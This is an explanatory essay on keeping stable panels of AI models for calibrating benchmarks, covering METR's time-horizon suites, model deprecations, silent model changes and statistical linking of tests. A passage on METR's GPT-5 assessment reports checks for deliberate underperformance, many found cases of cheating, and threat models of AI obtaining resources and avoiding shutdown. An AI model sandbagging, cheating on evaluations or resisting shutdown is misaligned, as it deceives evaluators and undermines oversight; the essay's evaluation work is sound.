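The first measurement did not establish that GPT-5 was below the 180-minute limit, because its confidence interval ran from 68 to 281 minutes. The later measurement's interval ran from 117 to 480 minutes. To be confident that a model was below the limit, a company would have needed the whole interval to be below it.

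Whether the company should keep the 180-minute limit depends on why it chose that number. If it believed that completing three-hour tasks was dangerous in itself, it should keep the limit and accept that GPT-5 may have passed it. If it instead looked at existing models and wanted to act when one became somewhat more capable than GPT-5, it should convert the limit to the new scale.

Panel models make it possible to convert the 180-minute limit from the old suite to the new one. On the old suite, the limit falls between the time horizons of GPT-5 (138 minutes) and Claude Opus 4.5 (289 minutes). On the new suite, their horizons are 214 and 320 minutes. The point at the same relative distance between them on a logarithmic scale is about 247 minutes, so GPT-5 would still be below the limit. The conversion is rough because both models' horizons are uncertain, but it avoids treating a change of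 method as a change in the model.

### What METR concluded about GPT-5

METR's actual assessment of GPT-5 did not depend on a limit like this. METR concluded that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to create either of two dangers: AI that made AI researchers more than ten times as fast, or AI that could obtain resources, keep itself running and avoid being shut down.

METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes other evidence besides the horizon. METR used AI to review GPT-5's reasoning, which helped it conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. The review also found many cases of cheating. OpenAI answered a checklist of questions about whether the results might be misleading.

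The rise in GPT-5's estimated time horizon from 138 to 214 minutes hardly changes the conclusion about the model. A horizon of about three and a half hours is still far from the nearly complete automation of engineering that METR thought a tenfold speed-up would require. METR's later report also relied on experience with real use, where agents did worse than on tidy benchmark tasks, and changing the task suite doesn't affect that experience.

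The forecast is more sensitive. In the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report, METR extrapolated from the growth of OpenAI's models to a worst-case time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. It thought most other extrapolations would give less than 20 hours, and judged that even 20 hours would be too short for either danger. If the worst case rose by 55%, as GPT-5's horizon did, it would be nearly 21 hours. The faster trend on the new suite would raise it further, and the March correction would lower it.

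That doesn't overturn METR's conclusion, because METR never said that models become dangerous at 20 hours. But it leaves no margin between the worst case and the highest figure METR explicitly considered. The worst case wasn't especially remote, either. In March 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, although that was another company's model, measured on the newer suite. Anyone still relying on the forecast should recalculate it with the revised horizons and trend, and reassess whether the result would be safe.

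## Why a panel wears out and how it is renewed

Updating such a forecast requires running the old models on the new tasks, which is often no longer possible. When METR released TH1.1, it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. METR says some of the others were no longer publicly available and some would have needed major changes to the scaffold. The rest had been far from the best models when they were released, so METR didn't expect them to change the trend.

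### Withdrawn models

Companies withdraw old models to free computing capacity for new ones. According to Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 2025), the cost of keeping models available grows roughly in proportion to their number. Anthropic also lists harm to research, especially research comparing past and current models, among the drawbacks of withdrawing them.

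METR's side-by-side comparison of TH1 and TH1.1 covered seven models. Within a year of its publication, none of them will be available through its developer's standard service:

| Model | Shutdown date | Time since release |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19 February 2026 | 12 months |
| GPT-4 0314 | 26 March 2026 | 36 months |
| GPT-4 1106 | 26 March 2026 | 29 months |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15 June 2026 | 13 months |
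| GPT-5 | 11 December 2026 | 16 months |
| o3 | 11 December 2026 | 20 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 22 January 2027 | 14 months |

The dates for the Claude models come from Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, and those for GPT-5 and o3 come from OpenAI's own list. The GPT-4 dates come from Make's *OpenAI model deprecations on March 26, 2026*, a notice from an automation service to its customers.

METR released its three task suites at ten-month intervals. A Claude model that lasts 12 to 14 months will usually be available during one change of suite, but rarely two.

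GPT-5 is also one of the two anchor models of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The other, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, no longer appears in Anthropic's table of current and recently retired models. The stored scores of both models can still fix the index's scale, but evaluators will have to use other models to link new benchmarks to it.

Evaluators have some ways to keep using a model after its developer shuts it down. OpenAI says developers can sometimes arrange dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown date. Amazon and Google run some of their own services for Claude models and set their own retirement dates. But moving a panel model to another company's service changes the test set-up, so evaluators should first repeat some old tasks there.

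Developers give widely varying notice before they retire a model. OpenAI promises at least six months for its main models, at least three for specialised ones such as the Codex series, and as little as two weeks for previews. Anthropic promises 60 days, though an August 2025 version of its *Model Deprecations* promised at least six months. METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure one model, so a preview could disappear before METR finished measuring it.

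Some withdrawals come without such notice. In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew its Mythos-class models worldwide after a US export-control order, as iTnews' *Anthropic pulls Mythos-class models globally* reported. Anthropic now lists Mythos 5 as active, so the withdrawal was apparently temporary, but an evaluator midway through a re-run would still have had to stop.

### Old models in new scaffolds

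A model can still be available but not work with the current test set-up. Most modern scaffolds use tool calling, in which the model replies in a fixed format that names a tool, such as a command line, and gives it an instruction. The scaffold carries out the instruction and returns the result to the model.

GPT-2 only continues a piece of text, and OpenAI never trained it to use the format that modern scaffolds require. In an unmodified modern scaffold, it would probably fail every task because of the format, including tasks of a few seconds that it can do. A horizon of zero would then be little evidence of its ability. METR had the same difficulty with GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

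Evaluators can write a special scaffold for the oldest models, but any score gap between old and new models will then include the effect of using different scaffolds. They can estimate that effect by running models of intermediate age in both. GPT-4o would be a reasonable choice, but OpenAI plans to shut it down on 14 January 2027.

They can also keep the old software running, as METR did for its last tests of two OpenAI models, but that becomes harder once nobody maintains it. HELM, for instance, has been in maintenance mode since June 2026, as Stanford CRFM announced.

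### When the name stays the same and the model changes

It is worse for a panel if a model changes without the evaluator noticing. The best-known study of such changes, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the models behind ChatGPT at the time. In the first version of the study, GPT-4's accuracy at judging whether a number is prime fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June. Outlets such as Scientific American (*Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*) reported this result.

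But all 500 numbers in that test were prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, also tested the models on 500 composite numbers. They found that the March version of GPT-4 nearly always answered that a number was prime, and the June version nearly always answered that it wasn't. GPT-3.5 had switched in the opposite direction. In most cases, none of the versions checked for factors, so the test had mainly detected a change in the models' default answer.

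Chen and colleagues then revised their test to use 500 primes and 500 composites:

| Model and prompt | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, told to reason step by step | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| GPT-4, asked only for the answer | 59.6% | 51.0% |
| GPT-3.5, told to reason step by step | 49.6% | 76.2% |
| GPT-3.5, asked only for the answer | 50.5% | 60.4% |

On the revised test, GPT-4's score fell by 33 points instead of 95. That test is fairer, but it may overstate the March version's ability. Chen and colleagues drew their composites at random, so many were even or ended in 5, and GPT-4 could recognise those from the last digit. Narayanan and Kapoor had removed every number with a factor below 30.

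The larger change was in how GPT-4 responded to the prompt. The June version did not follow the instruction to reason step by step, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4. The same thing happened when GPT-4 had to count the "happy numbers" in an interval. (A number is happy if repeatedly adding up the squares of its digits eventually gives 1.) Its accuracy fell from 83.6% to 35.2%, which a habit of answering yes or no can't explain.

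Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between a model's capability and its behaviour, and argue that only GPT-4's behaviour had clearly changed. The June version may still have been able to reason through the problems with a different prompt. That distinction matters for claims that GPT-4 had become less capable, but an evaluator who reuses an old prompt can still be misled by the change in behaviour. If the name "GPT-4" had referred to the earlier version in one test and the June version in the next, the second test would have looked much harder than it was.

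The results are a reason to use dated snapshots in a panel and to record their full names. They are not evidence that snapshots change, because both versions in the study were dated snapshots. OpenAI still offers "chat-latest", a name that refers to different snapshots over time, and OpenAI's *Changelog* says the company will regularly update the snapshot behind that name.

After a model is shut down, requests that use its exact name may go to a different model. When OpenAI withdrew the old versions of GPT-4, Make sent its customers' requests to GPT-4.1 and warned that its menu might still show the old name. From 1 December 2026, Google automatically redirects requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to oaoage's *AI モデルの廃止・停止日の一覧（OpenAI・Claude・Gemini）*, a Japanese list compiled from the developers' own pages. An evaluator who missed the announcement could run a new test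 on "Gemini 2.5 Pro" and get plausible results from a different model.

Evaluators can guard against this by repeating some stored questions before each new measurement. Comparing average scores is a weak check, because a fall from 50% to 45% would barely stand out from chance even with 800 independent attempts before and 800 after. Comparing the answers themselves is often more sensitive. On the happy-number task, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose by about 18 points, but 77% of its final answers changed. An unchanged model's answers also vary between runs, so evaluators need to know how often they normally differ.

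### Too weak for the new test

A panel would wear out even if every model stayed available and unchanged, because new tests get harder and old models' scores fall towards the minimum. Researchers can use Epoch's formula to calculate how much information is lost.

In that formula, a model's expected score p depends on its capability C, and the curve is steepest at 50%. A small rise in capability raises the score by αp(1 − p) times as much, where α is the benchmark's slope. The random variation in a single right-or-wrong answer has a variance of p(1 − p). Statisticians define the information in one answer as the square of the first quantity divided by the second:

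information = α²p(1 − p)

At a score of 50%, p(1 − p) is 0.25. At 1% it is 0.0099, so each answer carries about 25 times less information. The standard error of the capability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total information. Here is what that means for an invented benchmark with a slope of 0.14, if its difficulty is already known:

| Model's score | Information relative to 50% | Standard error with 200 questions | Questions needed to match 50% |
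|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 1.0 points | 200 |
| 20% | 64% | 1.3 points | about 310 |
| 10% | 36% | 1.7 points | about 560 |
| 1% | 4% | 5.1 points | about 5,050 |

The same loss occurs at the top of the scale, where an answer carries as little information at a score of 99% as at 1%. The table gives some support to Epoch AI's rule that a model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90%, because an answer within those limits carries at least 36% of the maximum information.

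ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test in which the model must explore unfamiliar environments, is an extreme case. The ARC Prize Foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that people could solve all of its environments when it launched in March, while the leading AI models scored under 1%. Running a panel of older models on it would have shown almost nothing except that the test was hard for AI, and repeating the test on those models would have added little.

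By November, ARC Prize had verified a score of 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra with the standard set-up. At that score, each answer gives about 21 times as much information as at 1%. Within eight months the benchmark had become useful for the newest models, but it was still not useful for the panel that existed when it came out. To link ARC-AGI-3 to earlier tests, evaluators need models released in between, which do reasonably well on it without reaching the ceiling of the earlier tests.

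### Too strong for the old test

Evaluators have to add new models to the panel before the old test reaches its ceiling, or they can't place those models on the old scale. METR was almost too late with TH1.1. In May 2026, it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The model's horizon was "at least 16 hours", with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of the suite's 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which relays a report by The Decoder.

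The information formula also applies to time horizons, with METR's slope β in place of α. At METR's average slope, a model with a 16-hour horizon would succeed on about 92% of one-hour tasks, and each attempt would provide 30% of the maximum information. On 8-minute tasks, it would succeed about 98% of the time, and each attempt would provide only 6%. The suite's many short tasks therefore can't make up for its shortage of long ones.

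A ceiling can also make a forecast impossible to check. In January 2026, Cotra forecast the longest horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with the middle 60% of her probability between about 15 and 40 hours. Nearly all of that range lies above 16 hours, so TH1.1 could have shown that the forecast was much too high, but not whether 20 or 40 hours was closer.

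METR's next suite, TH2, has longer tasks than TH1.1. The best models for comparing the two suites are those that TH1.1 can still measure and that can complete more than a few of the new tasks. Claude Opus 4.6, with its horizon of about 12 hours, should succeed on about 30% of 32-hour tasks, GPT-5 on about 13%, and GPT-4 on almost none. Opus 4.6 is therefore much more useful for the comparison than either, but Anthropic has promised to keep it available only until 5 February 2027.

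### The cost of upkeep

METR says a model's runs should take about a day in theory, but they often need restarts because the software breaks or tasks need fixing. Including elicitation and checks, each model takes at least one to two weeks, so measuring a panel of ten one after another would take at least 10 to 20 weeks.

That time is then unavailable for work on new models. METR says it has limited capacity and may skip some releases entirely. In its list as of May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 had no horizon yet. This probably explains why METR didn't spend several more months on models from 2023 and 2024.

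Evaluators can save money by running each new method on only part of the panel, since full runs on models that score at the floor or ceiling would be mostly wasted. When the scaffold or scoring rule changes, a few models may be enough to show whether the effect is large.

### Keeping only the best models

METR's third reason for leaving out models was that they had been far from the frontier at release. Leaving them out saves work and does little harm to a trend of the best models, which would not have included them. But it changes the composition of the panel. Of the 33 models with TH1 estimates, 17 had set a record at release, compared with 11 of the 14 with TH1.1 estimates, so the number of other models fell from 16 to 3.

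All seven models in METR's side-by-side comparison came from OpenAI or Anthropic. The same table lists only an old estimate for xAI's Grok 4, and the comparison omits the open models from DeepSeek, Qwen and others that METR had measured on the old suite. The rise of about 23% in the horizons of the 2025 models is therefore based on five leading models from two companies, and may not apply to the small, cheap or open models that many people use.

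Smaller models may be more sensitive to a scaffold than the leading closed models, and open models may have had more training aimed at public benchmarks. If a new suite removed tasks that the open models had seen, their scores would fall while those of the leading closed models stayed the same. An evaluator whose panel contained only record-setting models would miss this drop.

Selecting models because they set records can also distort the comparison between two methods. Suppose three models each have a true horizon of 100 minutes, and random errors of about 20% affect each measurement. The highest of the three results will be about 118 minutes on average. If evaluators keep only that model and measure it again with the new method, they should expect about 100 minutes, so the new method will seem to lower the horizon by 15%. METR's results for 2025 models rose instead, so this effect was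 not the main influence on them, though it could have hidden part of the rise.

A panel should therefore include a few models that were never the best, chosen before anyone sees their results on the new method. Some of them can also replace lost members at the low end of the scale. A small recent model might be about as capable as GPT-4 and work with modern scaffolds. It can help calibrate a new test in that range, but it can't replace GPT-4 in a historical trend, which has to show how good the best model was in 2023.

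### Open models as permanent members

Open models are the obvious permanent members of a panel, because evaluators can keep their own copies of the files.

Keeping the files is not quite enough, because software and hardware also affect the results. If evaluators rent the model from a hosting company, they face the faults Epoch found, such as shortened answers and ignored settings. METR looks for a provider with stable and correct service, and requires that the provider keep no data because many of METR's tasks are private. These conditions limit the choice of providers, and one that meets them may later stop offering the model.

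Evaluators are safer running the model themselves and storing the serving software and settings with it. They should also store a set of reference answers to check a new installation against the old one. This takes more work than renting, but the work doesn't have to be repeated for every test.

Open models can't fill the whole panel, because the strongest models are often closed. While the closed models are still available, a mixed panel also lets evaluators check whether open and closed models respond the same way to a new method.

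### Preserved weights and last tests

Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. Weights are the numbers a model learned in training, so keeping them means Anthropic could bring an old model back. It hopes to make past models public again at some point, but has set no date.

In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, Mowshowitz said the company's promise to preserve model weights went beyond anything he had seen from other AI companies, but that practical access to old models was still missing. A panel depends on that access because evaluators have to run its models to calibrate a new method.

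Claude Opus 3 is the one partial exception so far. Anthropic retired the model on 5 January 2026 but still offers it on request through its interface. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says that Anthropic intends to grant access liberally but isn't committing to do the same for every model. The company chose Opus 3 largely because users loved its character and researchers found it interesting. An evaluator would probably have chosen Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which fixes one end of Epoch's scale.

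Anthropic's argument about cost applies to keeping every model publicly available all the time, but a panel needs much less. If a developer loaded an old model for two weeks whenever an important new test came out, evaluators could do most of what they need. The developer would still have to maintain the old serving software, but the computing cost would be small compared with that of a permanent public service.

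Until developers offer this, evaluators can test models before they are withdrawn. METR ran GPT-4-32k-0314 and o1-preview, an early reasoning model, on its new tasks before OpenAI withdrew both models. Without GPT-4-32k-0314, METR would have had one fewer estimate at the early end of its trend since 2023, where each model has the most influence.

Such a rescue works only if the new tasks exist before the model is shut down. TH2 came out on 20 November 2026, three weeks before GPT-5's shutdown date. A benchmark released in January will be too late for GPT-5. Evaluators with unfinished tasks could run the drafts on a model that is about to be shut down and discard any faulty tasks later. They should also save the complete outputs for re-analysis.

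### Replacing a few members at a time

Evaluators eventually have to replace most members of a panel. If they replace them all at once, no model will have taken both the old test and the new one. Replacing a few at a time keeps the tests connected, but the connection becomes less certain with every change.

Suppose each link between one test and the next has a typical random error of s points. If the errors are independent, their variances add, so after k links the variance is ks² and the typical error is s√k. For example, if the typical error is 2 points per link, it is 2 × √4 = 4 points after four links.

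The error of each link depends on how many models have taken both tests. Suppose that a single model gives a link with an error of 5 points, and that different models' errors are independent:

| Models that took both tests | Error of one link | Error after four links |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 points | 10.0 points |
| 4 | 2.5 points | 5.0 points |
| 6 | 2.0 points | 4.1 points |
| 8 | 1.8 points | 3.5 points |

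If a panel of eight models loses two members between tests, six remain to link the old test to the new one. Evaluators can bring the number back to eight by also running the two newcomers on the old test. This takes little extra work, but it is possible only if the newcomers are not already at the old test's ceiling. In practice, the gain from extra models will be smaller than in the table, because models from one developer tend to share errors.

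The square-root rule also underestimates the total error if the errors tend to go in the same direction. Developers may train on public tests, so panel models could have inflated scores on each old test and lower scores on each new one. Evaluators would then overestimate the difficulty of every new test and overrate later models. An error of 2 points in the same direction at each link adds up to 8 points after four links, and adding more models with the same problem doesn't reduce it.

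Permanent members let evaluators check the chain by comparing distant tests directly, but the floor limits how far apart those tests can be. Suppose a permanent member scores 50% on the first test, and each new test has a slope of 0.14 and is 20 points harder than the last. The model will score about 6% on the second test and 0.4% on the third. It can help check one change of test, perhaps two, before it is too weak to be useful.

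METR's time horizons are less exposed to this problem because METR places each suite's tasks on a scale of human working time, in minutes, and so doesn't need older models to link the suites. But METR has timed people on few of the long tasks, and if its time estimates for those tasks are wrong, the newest part of the scale will be wrong too.

Evaluators can also carry some tasks over from one suite to the next, as METR did with most of the tasks in TH1. The easier tasks include some that the panel's older models can still complete, and shared tasks link the two suites even when few models have been tested on both. Shared tasks have to stay private, however, because years of use give them more time to leak into training data.
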